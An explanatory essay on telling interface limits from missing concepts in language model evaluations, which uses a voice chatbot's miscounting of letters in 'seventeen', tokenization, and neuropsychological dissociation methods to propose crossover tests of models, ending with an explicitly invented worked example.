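# Telling interface limits from missing concepts in language model evaluations

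## What lies between a model's knowledge and its answer?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers test what a model can do mostly by asking it questions and scoring the answers. A wrong answer may mean that the model lacks the concept being tested. The model may also have the concept but fail because of the form of the question, the form of the required answer or too little room to work through the problem. Psychologists face a similar problem with young children, who sometimes fail a task only because they have misunderstood what the experimenter wants. The problem is harder with language models because the obstacles are unfamiliar and a person reading the question on a screen cannot see them.

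Counting the letters in a word is the standard example. On 13 September 2026, a content creator who goes by Husk posted a video in which Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". The correct answer is four. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, reported that the chatbot answered three, spelled the word aloud correctly, and then answered three again. Husk objected several times, but the chatbot kept the same answer to the end.

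The chatbot named GPT-6, one of OpenAI's strongest models, as the model behind its answers. But an OpenAI employee told Husk that voice mode was running on GPT-Live-1, an older model that can hand hard questions to a stronger one and had not done so in this conversation. The video is therefore evidence about a fast conversational model working alone, not about GPT-6. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker*, Husk had already put the same question to GPT-Live-1 in July, within a day or so of its release, and got "two". GPT-Live-1 also miscounted the r's in "strawberry" for another user, though most models could count them by then. Voice mode now runs on GPT-Live-1.1, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* help page.

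Husk also spoke the question instead of typing it. The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models: one transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. GPT-Live-1 instead processes incoming sound continuously while it produces its own, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), which does not describe how the model encodes that sound. The usual explanation of letter-counting errors concerns typed text, so it may not apply to the video. It is still the place to start, because researchers have studied typed text most closely.

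### How text becomes numbers

Before a language model reads typed text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, a process called tokenization. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one, that the model receives as a single numbered unit.

Most tokenizers decide where to split text using byte-pair encoding, which Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, describe as the de facto standard. It began in 1994 as a way to compress data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it because translation systems of the time typically had a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and handled other words badly. Their procedure starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, and joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol.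 It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the designer wants.

*Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, a Hugging Face lesson, gives a small example. Its text consists of "hug" ten times, "pug" five times, "pun" twelve times, "bun" four times and "hugs" five times. The letters u and g are adjacent in "hug", "pug" and "hugs", which makes 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 occurrences, more than for any other pair, so "ug" becomes the first new symbol.

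| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | How "hugs" now splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | h, u, g, s |
| 1 | u + g | 20 | h, ug, s |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | h, ug, s |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug, s |

Pair frequency determines each merge. Before the first merge, p and u were the second most common pair, with 17 occurrences. The first merge made the u of "pug" part of "ug", which left p and u with only 12 occurrences, fewer than u and n. How a tokenizer splits one word thus depends on which other words were common in the text it learned from. After these three merges, the tokenizer can also split a word that was not in that text, such as "bug", which becomes "b" and "ug".

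Real vocabularies come from the same procedure on a much larger scale. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens: 256 byte values, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text marker. OpenAI's notes to its tokenizer, *tiktoken*, give an average of about four bytes per token, or roughly four English letters.

The step after the splitting matters for counting letters because it replaces each symbol with its number in the vocabulary, and the model receives only the numbers. Suppose we number the toy vocabulary in order, so that g is 1, s is 5 and hug is 9. "Hugs" then enters the model as 9, 5. Asking how many times g occurs in "hugs" is in effect asking how many times 1 occurs in 9, 5. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so no arithmetic on them can recover the g.

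The encoding is reversible, as OpenAI points out, so anyone with the vocabulary table can turn 9, 5 back into "hugs". But the model does not receive the table. It must have learned whatever it knows about the spelling of token 9 in training, for instance from texts in which people spell words out or mistype them. Some designers avoid this difficulty by feeding models single bytes, but that makes sequences much longer and requires more computation, which Alqahtani and colleagues still consider a serious concern in practice.

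### Five stages from question to answer

When someone types Husk's question to an ordinary text model, things can go wrong in five places before the reply appears, the first of which is tokenization.

During input encoding, the tokenizer turns the question into numbers. If the question asks how many times "e" occurs in "seventeen" and the word is encoded as one or two tokens, the four e's don't appear in the input as separate items.

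The model next builds an internal representation. It turns each token number into a long list of learned values and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes them based on the surrounding tokens. Partway up the stack, the activity for "seventeen" can contain information that its token number does not, such as that the word names a number, that it often comes before "years old", and perhaps how it is spelled. The model may learn some of this information poorly. If people seldom spell out a word, for example, the activity may capture its meaning well but not its spelling.

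The model must then perform the operation, in this case finding the e's and counting them. A model could have all nine letters in order and still count the double e in "-teen" as one, giving a total of three. GPT-Live-1 answered three in September, but the video doesn't show whether it made this mistake.

The operation needs room for intermediate steps. A model that has to answer at once sends its input through the layers a single time, whereas one that writes out its reasoning first can use each written step as input for the next. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, compare this to a student who fails to solve a problem mentally but succeeds at once with pen and paper. They also describe an experimental model that writes nothing down but can repeat part of its internal processing as many times as the experimenter chooses before it answers.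 It had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because the *blank* were too big. Given the same question, the same model favoured "jars" with few repetitions and came to favour the correct answer, "glow sticks", with more. A live voice system may have especially little room for intermediate steps because, as OpenAI's engineers explain in *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live*, any delay in computing a reply can become an audible pause.

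Finally, the model has to give its answer in some format, such as a digit, a word, or a choice between options, and errors can arise at this step. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traces a counting failure to one processing block inside the model. The block reacted to the format of the prompt and replaced a correctly encoded count with a fixed wrong one. The paper compares answers in words with answers in digits on only one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and its close analysis uses single prompts. The finding therefore shows that this kind of failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

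A model's output can feed back into earlier stages. When a model spells out a word before counting its letters, those letters become input as separate tokens. Writing down intermediate steps can therefore fix the encoding as well as allow more computation. If scores rise after an instruction to think step by step, an evaluator does not yet know which of the two helped.

### Three kinds of failure

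An interface limit is a failure that occurs because the model does not receive the needed information in usable form or cannot give its answer in the required form. For example, a model might miscount the letters in a word because the word arrives as a token whose spelling the model never learned. If this is the cause, the model should count correctly when the user types the word with spaces, as in "s e v e n t e e n", because each letter will then normally get its own token.

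In a use failure, the model has the information and the concept but does not apply them in this setting. For example, it can spell "seventeen" and count the items in a list, but when asked how many e's the word has, it gives a number without doing either. The input needs no repair, and an instruction to spell the word first and keep a tally may be enough. Failures caused by too little working space are also use failures, because the model has the information and the concept but the setting keeps it from combining them.

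A missing concept, or conceptual failure, is an inability to apply a concept in any form of input or answer. Letter counting, for example, requires the concept of how many times something occurs. A model without that concept would miscount letters typed apart, words in a list and dots in a picture, however many intermediate steps it could write out. Because the definition covers every format, reliable success in one fair format is enough to show that a model has the concept, while many failures in one format are very weak evidence that it doesn't.

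There is direct evidence for something like use failures. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested whether a model called Qwen-32B could say how many words were in a list of common words, such as "beach door window letter bird". Each word is exactly one token, so tokenization does not obscure the number of items. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity, to recover the length of the list. The probe was right for 75 percent of the lists of twelve words and for at least 85 percent at every other length. At some odd lengths, the model's own answers were right a quarter of the time or less, and at one length they were never right. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, report a similar mismatch for letter counts in small open models. A probe's success does not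 prove that the model could have used the count, but it makes it hard to maintain that the model has no information about the length.

The simplest interface explanation, that the chatbot lacked access to the letters, does not fit the failure Husk recorded. The chatbot spelled the word correctly, so it had the letters at least while it was producing them, and they stayed in the conversation afterward. It may have been a use failure, in which the chatbot repeated its first answer in later replies instead of counting again, or a real gap in counting. The "two" from July is a small clue that the model was guessing, since a model that always took the double e for one letter should have answered three both times. Husk could have tested this further by reading out a string of separate letters, or a list of words, and asking the same model to count those.

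ChatGPT Voice as a whole system had a use failure, whatever happened inside GPT-Live-1. The product includes access to a stronger model, which would very probably have counted the e's correctly, but the voice model did not hand the question over to it. Landymore reports that when Husk asked why a user's objections did not trigger the handover, the OpenAI employee conceded that this was a "good point".

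### Competence, performance and task demands

Linguists and psychologists describe the gap between ability and answer with the terms competence and performance. Chomsky distinguished them in 1965, using competence for the knowledge that underlies an ability and performance for the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Talk of a model's "knowledge" invites argument, so Millière and Rathkopf offer more neutral definitions. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student fails an exam out of nerves or passes by cheating. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a false-belief test, which requires reasoning about what someone wrongly believes. A model not trained to follow instructions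 may be unable to reply in the required format, yet still assign a higher probability to the correct ending of the story. Models can also pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure. The "strawberry" question is now so famous that developers may well have trained models on it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) includes a handful of conversations from November 2025 in which leading models could answer the plain question but struggled with slight variants, such as a misspelling with an extra r. With less famous words, a model can use length as a clue, since a letter that occurs three times usually needs a long word. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) describes a counting test that this shortcut spoiled.

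An auxiliary task demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) give the example of an arithmetic test. Using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder, whereas putting the same sums in a story adds a demand for reading comprehension. They therefore consider a test with fewer auxiliary demands a purer measure of the ability, and not necessarily a more lenient one. In one of their comparisons, the high-demand test shows a model two sentences, asks which is more grammatical and requires "1" or "2" as the answer. The low-demand test checks whether the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Across the four abilities they studied, models scored lower on the high-demand versions, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters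 (the values a model learns) and less training. It can be hard to tell beforehand which format is more demanding. Hu and Frank treated free answers as harder than a choice between options, but they acknowledge that another team found the reverse, possibly because it had made its wrong options deliberately tempting.

### Blaming the concept and blaming the interface

When a language model passes a test, researchers usually ask whether it had memorized the answers. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers are rarely as cautious about failures, and they describe a case in which this led to a wrong conclusion. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few worked examples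 before the test sentences, the models did as well as people or better without any retraining, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

Someone who concludes too early that a model lacks a concept will underestimate what the model can do once a user repairs the input or supplies a tool. "This model cannot count letters" may be accurate when the model has to reply at once to typed words, but the same model may succeed when it can run a line of Python. For decisions about which tasks to hand over to a system or what safeguards it needs, the second result is the one that matters, because people will use the model with its tools switched on.

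It is at least as easy to make the opposite mistake and blame the test when the model lacks the concept. Every test has some feature that a model's defenders can call auxiliary, so the argument quickly ends in disagreement, as it did over letter puzzles. In one such puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, and changing MNO in the same way gives MNQ. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or surpassed the average person on a range of such analogies. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, so that "two letters further on" had to follow an unfamiliar order, and the models' scores fell. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which models do badly without tools, and that counting is separate from analogy.

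Millière and Rathkopf think this reply could explain the drop, though they grant that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take along the shuffled alphabet. People may find this easier because they can look back at the printed letters. The scores alone cannot settle whether taking those steps is a separate task or part of seeing the analogy. An experiment can settle the narrower question of whether trouble with counting caused the drop, by giving the model a reliable way to count positions and leaving the analogy unchanged. If the scores recover, Webb and colleagues have a case, but if they stay low, the model has a real gap that trouble with counting does not explain.

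Millière (2024) warns in *Language Models as Models of Language* that it is inconsistent to attribute people's errors to performance but treat every error by a model as proof of missing competence. It is also inconsistent to excuse a model's errors for reasons we would reject from a person. We would not accept that bad wording caused a student's failure if the student kept failing after the examiner reworded the question. A user who asks how many e's are in "seventeen" gets the same wrong answer whether the cause is an interface limit or a missing concept.

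## How do neuropsychologists tell one damaged function from another?

Neuropsychologists study how brain damage changes what people can do, and the failures they see often have several possible causes. A patient who cannot repeat a short list of numbers may have trouble hearing them, remembering them or saying them. To find out which, neuropsychologists usually give the patient other tasks and see which ones the patient also does badly. They call it a dissociation when damage impairs performance on one task but does not affect performance on another, or affects it much less.

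### Why one dissociation is not enough

In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber explained why a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one ability but spares another, doesn't prove that the damaged area serves only the impaired ability. Davies (2010) reconstructs his argument in *Double Dissociation*. Damage to the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain makes it hard to tell things apart by sight. Even if someone with this damage can still tell things apart by touch, the temporal lobes may serve both senses, and the visual task may simply be easier to disrupt.

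Karl Lashley's experiments with rats show how this can happen. Rats had serious trouble with a complex maze after losing more than 15 percent of their cortex, wherever the damage was, but could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50 percent. A rat that has lost a third of its cortex will therefore fail the complex maze and run the simple one, but this is no reason to think that rats have a separate brain system for each maze.

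Teuber's remedy was to look for damage elsewhere in the brain that had the opposite effect, impairing touch but sparing sight. If touch were simply more robust than sight, it should never fail alone. The two opposite patterns together make a double dissociation, in which patient A does well on task I and badly on task II, and patient B does the reverse. Teuber also required the two patients to have damage in different places. Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped this requirement because they want to know what components the mind has, not where they are in the brain.

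### Two patients with opposite memory problems

The best-known double dissociation involves two memory patients, HM and KF. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, HM could not commit new events to long-term memory, but his short-term memory was intact, and he could repeat six digits in order. This fit the dominant model of the 1960s, in which information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Under that model, HM could have lost something that only long-term memory needs.

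The same model predicted that nobody with a badly damaged short-term memory could have a good long-term memory. When the psychologist Elizabeth Warrington told Tim Shallice about a patient who had both, he replied that this was "theoretically impossible", as Davies recounts. The patient was KF, a 28-year-old man who had injured his head in a motorcycle accident eleven years earlier. Warrington and Shallice (1969), in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*, report that he correctly repeated 12 of 20 pairs of spoken digits but only one of 20 strings of four. Yet he learned a list of ten words in seven attempts, while people without brain damage took nine on average. Two months later he still remembered seven of the words.

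Much of the paper is about ruling out simpler explanations. KF repeated 29 of 30 pairs of digits at one digit every two seconds, but only 8 of 30 at two digits per second, so he might just have been slow to make out what he heard. To test this, Warrington and Shallice read him long lists of digits or letters, one per second, and asked him to tap whenever he heard a particular one. He caught 39 of 40. He also caught 28 of 30 when asked to tap at the name of any country, colour or animal, which he could not have done by sound alone.

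Tests also showed that KF's difficulty was not in speaking. He did no better overall when he could point to printed digits instead of saying them. Reducing the amount he had to say did not help either. When he had to repeat only one digit of a pair, without knowing beforehand which one, he was right only 8 times out of 20.

Warrington and Shallice then tested KF with printed digits. He correctly reported 19 of 20 pairs, against 12 of 20 when he heard the digits. A printed digit stays in view for longer than a spoken one lasts, so they also flashed pairs of digits for a quarter of a second, and he reported all 20 correctly. His impairment was mainly in short-term memory for words and numbers he heard. If they had tested him only by ear, they could easily have concluded that he could not hold two digits in mind at all.

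### What the inference assumes

Davies describes three assumptions neuropsychologists must make to draw conclusions about healthy minds from patients such as HM and KF. One is modularity, the assumption that the mind has somewhat independent components. If every part of the mind took part equally in every task, damage could not remove one ability and leave the others alone.

Subtractivity is the assumption that brain damage can impair or remove components of the mind but does not add new ones or reorganize the rest on a large scale. If this holds, what a patient can still do shows what the remaining parts of an ordinary mind can do. Patients may find workarounds, which are compatible with subtractivity if they use surviving components in a new way. A normal score therefore does not show that the patient did the task in the normal way.

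The third assumption, universality, is that all healthy people have the same components connected in the same way, though they may differ in how well each component works. Without universality, HM and KF might have had differently organized memories before their injuries, and we could learn nothing about anyone else by comparing them.

If we accept these assumptions, the two patients together are evidence against the old model. They support a model in which information can reach long-term memory without going through the short-term store that KF had lost. The two cases do not show that the two kinds of memory have nothing in common.

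### When one damaged system looks like two

Neuropsychologists use double dissociations to rule out the explanation that one task is simply harder than the other, but Shallice showed in 1988 that some double dissociations do not rule it out. He used the term resource artefact for a dissociation that arises only because one task demands more of a single shared system than the other. His example was a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, which can be explained without supposing that the brain has separate systems for the two.

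Suppose that a mental system has a limited amount of some resource, which damage reduces. We can plot a patient's score on a task against the amount of resource left, which gives a performance/resource curve. The curve's shape can differ from task to task, and the only restriction is that more of the resource never lowers the score.

Here is an invented case in which both tasks depend on the same system:

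| | Resource left | Score on task I | Score on task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Patient A | 70 | 95 | 70 |
| Patient B | 30 | 10 | 30 |

Scores on task I hold up under mild damage and collapse under severe damage, while scores on task II decline steadily as damage increases. Patient A, who has mild damage, therefore does better on task I, and patient B, who has severe damage, does better on task II. Davies uses the term DD1 for any pattern in which one patient performs task I significantly better than task II and another does the reverse. Here the two patients differ only in the amount of damage, even though their scores look like a double dissociation.

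Davies's other pattern, DD2, compares the patients with each other on each task. Patient A must do significantly better than patient B on task I, and B must do significantly better than A on task II. The patients in the table do not meet this condition, since A does better than B on both tasks.

A single system cannot produce DD2 with any choice of curves, as long as neither curve ever falls as the resource grows. Either A has at least as much of the resource as B, or B has at least as much as A. In the first case, A must score at least as well as B on task II. In the second, B must score at least as well as A on task I. Either result contradicts DD2.

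The patients HM and KF show a double dissociation. HM could repeat six digits and KF could reliably repeat only one, but KF could learn new material and HM could not. We therefore cannot explain their difference as milder and more severe damage to a single memory system.

The proof depends on being able to rank all damage on one scale. When that isn't possible, DD2 can arise without separate systems. Suppose that both tasks use the same two components, but task I relies more on one and task II relies more on the other. Partial damage to either component will then mostly affect one task, even though both tasks use both components. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) compares inferring separate systems from such a pattern to a mistake about digestion. One person is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. It would be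 wrong to conclude that people digest the two foods with separate systems, since almost everything involved is the same.

Chater also points out that an injury may affect two tasks differently only because the tasks allow different substitutes. A healthy person uses their legs and right hand both to pick fruit and to write on a blackboard. An injured right hand ruins their handwriting, but they can still pick fruit with the left. Injured legs ruin their fruit picking, but they can still write sitting down. Problems like these have led some researchers to look for stricter patterns, such as the reversed association.

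### How big a difference counts

"Well" and "badly" still need definitions. Conventionally, a patient shows a classical dissociation if they score below the normal range on one task and within it on the other. But the two scores can be almost equal, with one just below the boundary and the other just above it.

The comparison group is often small, because it has to resemble the patient. For a study of a rare disease in South Africa, *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations* (Ferreira-Correia, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) compared each patient with about 20 healthy people of similar age, education and language background. It used a test by Crawford and Howell that allows for the uncertainty in such a small group. The test divides the distance between the patient's score and the group's mean by *s*√((*n* + 1)/*n*), where *s* is the group's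 standard deviation (a measure of how widely its scores spread) and *n* is its size.

Suppose that 20 healthy people average 50 on each of two tasks, with a standard deviation of 10. Under the usual 5 percent threshold for unusually low scores, a score below about 32.3 counts as a deficit. By the conventional definition, a patient who scores 32 on one task and 33 on the other would have a classical dissociation, which is unreasonable because the scores differ by only one point.

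John Crawford and Paul Garthwaite therefore also test the difference between the patient's two scores. They express each score in standard deviations from the healthy group's mean and check whether the gap is unusual compared with the gaps among healthy people. Under their criteria, both classical and strong dissociations require an unusual gap. The dissociation is classical if the patient has a deficit on only one task, and strong if the patient has deficits on both, as when someone is somewhat impaired at reading words and almost unable to read invented ones.

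The patient in the example is 1.8 standard deviations below the mean on one task and 1.7 below it on the other, a gap of 0.1. How unusual a gap is depends on the correlation between the two tasks in healthy people. If the correlation is *r*, the gaps have a standard deviation of about √(2 − 2*r*). These tasks have a correlation of 0.5, so the standard deviation is about 1 and a gap of 0.1 is very common. Even a gap of 1 would be ordinary, but if the correlation were 0.9, the same gap would be more than twice the standard deviation.

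Testing the difference also guards against the common mistake of treating "no deficit" as evidence that an ability is intact. "No deficit" only means that the score was not low enough to count as one, which can easily happen when the control group is small or the test is imprecise. For a similar reason, Davies warns that two opposite classical dissociations can still fall short of DD2. Patient A may be just below the boundary on task II and patient B just above it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

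### What damaged neural networks showed

Reading provided another influential double dissociation. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) describes a patient, KT, who could read regular and invented words perfectly but read only 47 percent of irregular words correctly. An English speaker with this problem might read "pint" to rhyme with "mint". Another patient, WB, read 90 percent of real words correctly but could not read even the simplest invented ones. Many researchers concluded that people have one route for looking up whole words and another for applying pronunciation rules.

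Artificial neural networks made this conclusion less certain. In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland trained a single network that correctly pronounced more than 97 percent of its 2,897 training words, including irregular ones. It read invented words worse than people do, but a later network largely closed the gap. If one network could learn to read both irregular and invented words, damaging one network might also produce both kinds of dissociation.

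In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) tried this with a simpler task. Their network had to copy eight binary digits, but flip the last three if the first four were all ones or all zeros. This gave 224 patterns that followed the copying rule and 32 exceptions. They trained the network, damaged it in various ways, and counted its errors.

| Connection removed | Errors on rule patterns | Errors on exceptions |
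|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to hidden unit 3 | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Input 2 to hidden unit 4 | 41.5% | 0.0% |

These two results meet the conditions for both DD1 and DD2, although nobody had built separate modules into the network. But the network had only 16 hidden units (the units between input and output), and some single connections mattered a lot. Bullinaria and Chater doubted that the result would carry over to larger networks, in which each connection contributes little.

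Later work mostly supported these doubts. Bullinaria, in *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems* (2003), reports that the apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as the networks grew, with regular items surviving damage better than irregular ones. One network with 100 hidden units also produced a resource artefact much like the one in the invented table. With moderate damage, it did better on frequent irregular items than on rare regular ones, but with more damage the reverse was true.

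Networks with a single route can still produce a double dissociation by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 1998) gives an early example. Davies describes a much larger experiment, in which Plunkett and Bandelow trained a network to form plurals and past tenses and made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1 percent of its connections. By their strictest definition, 126 copies kept the regular verbs and lost the irregular ones, and one copy did the reverse. The chance that two copies picked at random form a double dissociation is therefore 2 × 126 × 1 / 13,720², or about 1.3 in a million.

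Davies accepts that such networks refute the rule that a double dissociation proves there are separate modules, but he denies that neuropsychology ever depended on this rule. Scientists almost always ask which available theory best explains their data, rather than deducing a theory from it. A double dissociation can make separate modules more probable without proving that they exist.

He illustrates this with a made-up example in which two patients have a 0.1 percent chance of showing a double dissociation if one system performs both tasks, and a 2.55 percent chance if there are two systems. Finding the double dissociation therefore multiplies the odds in favour of two systems by 25.5. If the odds were 100 to 1 against two systems beforehand, they are now about 4 to 1 against, so a single system is still more likely despite the strong evidence. Learning that the patients have damage in different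 places raises the multiplier to 50.5, so Teuber's discarded requirement was useful.

This kind of calculation works only if we know how the patients were found. The figure of 1.3 in a million applies to two damaged networks picked at random. Someone who searched all 13,720 copies for a double dissociation would have been certain to find one. Neuropsychologists look for striking patients, and they are more likely to write about one with an odd pattern than one who is bad at everything. Each such report is therefore weaker evidence than if the patients had been sampled at random.

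### Lost knowledge and knowledge out of reach

Dissociations help to separate abilities, but they do not settle whether a patient who cannot name a camel has lost the knowledge of what a camel is or cannot get at it. Neuropsychologists call these a storage deficit and an access deficit. The distinction resembles the one between a missing concept and a use failure in a language model. From 1979 onward, Warrington, Shallice and their colleagues developed criteria for telling them apart:

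| Test | Storage deficit | Access deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the same items again | The same items fail | Different items fail |
| Give a cue, such as the first sound of the word | Little help | Often helps |
| Compare common and rare words | Rare words fare much worse | Little difference |
| Leave more time between questions | Little help | Often helps |

If damage destroys knowledge, no hint or pause should bring it back, and knowledge that people use often should survive longer. If the knowledge is still there, a patient may retrieve it on one occasion and not on another. Extra time can help because retrieval may need to recover after each use.

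The standard example of a storage deficit is semantic dementia, in which the front parts of the temporal lobes waste away and patients gradually lose their knowledge of concepts. *The semantic storage loss score* describes a test for this loss. Patients name pictures, and when they fail, they hear the first two sounds of the word. If that does not help, the examiner says the whole word and asks them to point to the right picture. The sounds give little help to people with severe storage deficits. By contrast, *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* describes patients with semantic aphasia, usually after a stroke, who respond well to cues and may fail an item in one task but not in another.

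Rapp and Caramazza (1993), in *On the distinction between deficits of access and deficits of storage*, objected that such criteria depend on a theory of how the mind stores and retrieves knowledge. Damage might leave a patient's stored knowledge of camels so weak that it suffices on some days and not on others, so the patient would be inconsistent despite having a storage deficit. If the route to intact knowledge were permanently blocked, the patient would fail the same items every time. The criteria therefore work only if stored knowledge is either present or absent and access problems are intermittent.

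Later findings make it hard to defend classifying every patient as having either lost knowledge or lost access to it. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* describes three patients who failed on certain items in both naming and matching tasks, as one would expect if they had lost the knowledge. They still knew other items, but named far fewer of them when the pictures appeared for only 20 milliseconds. The paper treats this as a sign of an additional access problem, though such a brief display also makes a picture harder to perceive. A diagnosis may therefore have to apply to particular items rather than to the whole patient.

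Access deficits also differ from one another. In *Varieties of semantic ‘access’ deficit in Wernicke’s aphasia and semantic aphasia*, Thompson, Robson and colleagues (2015) gave two groups of stroke patients with access deficits a matching task that reused a small set of related items, so that the right answer on one trial was a wrong option on the next. Patients with Wernicke's aphasia, who have particular trouble understanding spoken words, improved at first as the items were repeated. Patients with semantic aphasia began well and then got worse, apparently because earlier answers interfered with later ones. Results from a test that repeats questions will be hard to interpret without a theory of how repetition affects the system being tested.

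### Seeing an object without recognizing it

Neuropsychologists separate failures of input from failures in later processing. In visual agnosia, for example, people cannot recognize objects by sight, and poor eyesight does not explain why. In 1890 the German neurologist Heinrich Lissauer distinguished two forms. People with apperceptive agnosia cannot combine what they see into a coherent shape. They may notice light, colour and movement but be unable to copy a simple drawing or pick out two matching shapes. People with associative agnosia can often copy a drawing of a key well enough for others to recognize it, but cannot tell what they have drawn.

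Copying is a useful test because it requires the patient to perceive the shape but not to know what the object is. A patient who fails to copy may have trouble seeing the shape or moving the pencil, so examiners also ask the patient to match shapes, which requires no drawing. If a patient can do both but cannot name the object, such as a key, the examiner can put a real one in the patient's hand. A patient who can name it by touch still has both the concept and the word, so the failure lies somewhere between seeing the shape and connecting it to that knowledge. If the patient also cannot name the key by touch or from a spoken description, and cannot show how to use one, lost knowledge is more plausible. Researchers have since borrowed clinical tests of this kind for vision models.

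A good score on the simpler task can still mislead. Some people with associative agnosia copy very slowly, line by line, and lose their place if someone interrupts them. Their finished drawings look normal, but they may never have seen the object as a whole. An examiner who doesn't watch the patient draw will miss these signs of a possible perceptual problem and conclude that perception is intact.

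## How would a dissociation test of a language model work?

A dissociation test of a language model compares forms of input, where neuropsychologists would compare patients. The evaluator gives one model two tasks, presents each task in two forms, and checks which form harms which task. For example, a model might be bad at counting letters and good at questions about word meaning when words are written normally, but the reverse when spaces separate the letters. If the model does better on one task with the first form and better on the other task with the second, the result is a crossover. Davies calls the same pattern in two patients DD2.

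Psychologists already run tests like this on healthy people. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) discusses experiments in which people see an image for a fraction of a second before a second image masks it. The hidden image can affect how fast people react to the second one, even if they hardly notice the hidden one. In experiments by Vorberg and colleagues, this effect grew from one condition to the next while people became worse at identifying the hidden image.

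In a single dissociation, people react to an image but show no awareness of it, and critics can always doubt that awareness was exactly zero. A crossover pattern avoids this objection because it depends only on which scores went up and which went down.

### Which assumptions carry over

A language model is in one respect a better subject than a patient, because an evaluator can test the same model with the same weights (the values it learned in training) in every condition. Neuropsychologists seldom know how a patient would have scored before the injury, so they have to compare the patient with other people. A model also can't get tired or benefit from practice if each question starts a new conversation.

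A dissociation test only works if the evaluator tests the same model each time. ChatGPT Voice can pass a question to a stronger model, so two conditions could test two different systems. The evaluator therefore needs a fixed version with tools and handovers switched off. Many systems also generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The evaluator can switch off this randomness or ask every question several times.

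Universality, the assumption that all healthy minds have the same components, matters only when someone wants to generalize a result to other models, which may have a different tokenizer, architecture or training. There is some evidence that different models are organized in similar ways. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, looked at which internal connections five models used for ten tasks, and grouped the tasks by similarity. They compared the models' groupings on an index where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of models averaged between 0.45 and 0.63, depending on the number of groups, but some pairs scored as low as 0.2. A result from one model is therefore a reason to expect something similar in another, but the other model still needs to be tested.

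Subtractivity, the assumption that damage only removes components, has to be adapted because separating the letters of a word removes nothing from the model. The evaluator has to assume instead that the new input changes the model's access to the letters and nothing else that matters to the task. This assumption can easily fail, since separated letters make the text longer and stranger and may hint that the model should go through them one by one. The evaluator can check for such effects by separating the letters of a different word in the question and leaving the word whose letters are to be counted joined. If letter counting improves just as much, access to the letters was not the reason.

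The test requires less modularity than neuropsychology does. It can work even if the model has no separate component for letters, as long as a change in the input can affect how well the letters reach the counting step without helping or harming the counting itself to the same degree.

Selective reporting is a worse problem with models than with patients. A neuropsychologist may wait years for a patient with a striking pattern, but an evaluator can try a hundred input formats in an afternoon and report the two whose results happen to cross over. An evaluator who has searched this way should repeat the test on new questions before drawing any conclusion.

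### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator chooses 200 words and writes two questions about each. One asks how many times a certain letter occurs in the word, and the other asks which of four options is closest to it in meaning. Each question comes in two forms that differ only in whether the word is written normally, as in "lantern", or with spaces between the letters, as in "l a n t e r n". The model has to answer immediately.

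| Task | Correct with joined letters | Correct with separated letters | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting | 110 of 200 (55%) | 186 of 200 (93%) | 80 | 4 |
| Word meaning | 184 of 200 (92%) | 156 of 200 (78%) | 6 | 34 |

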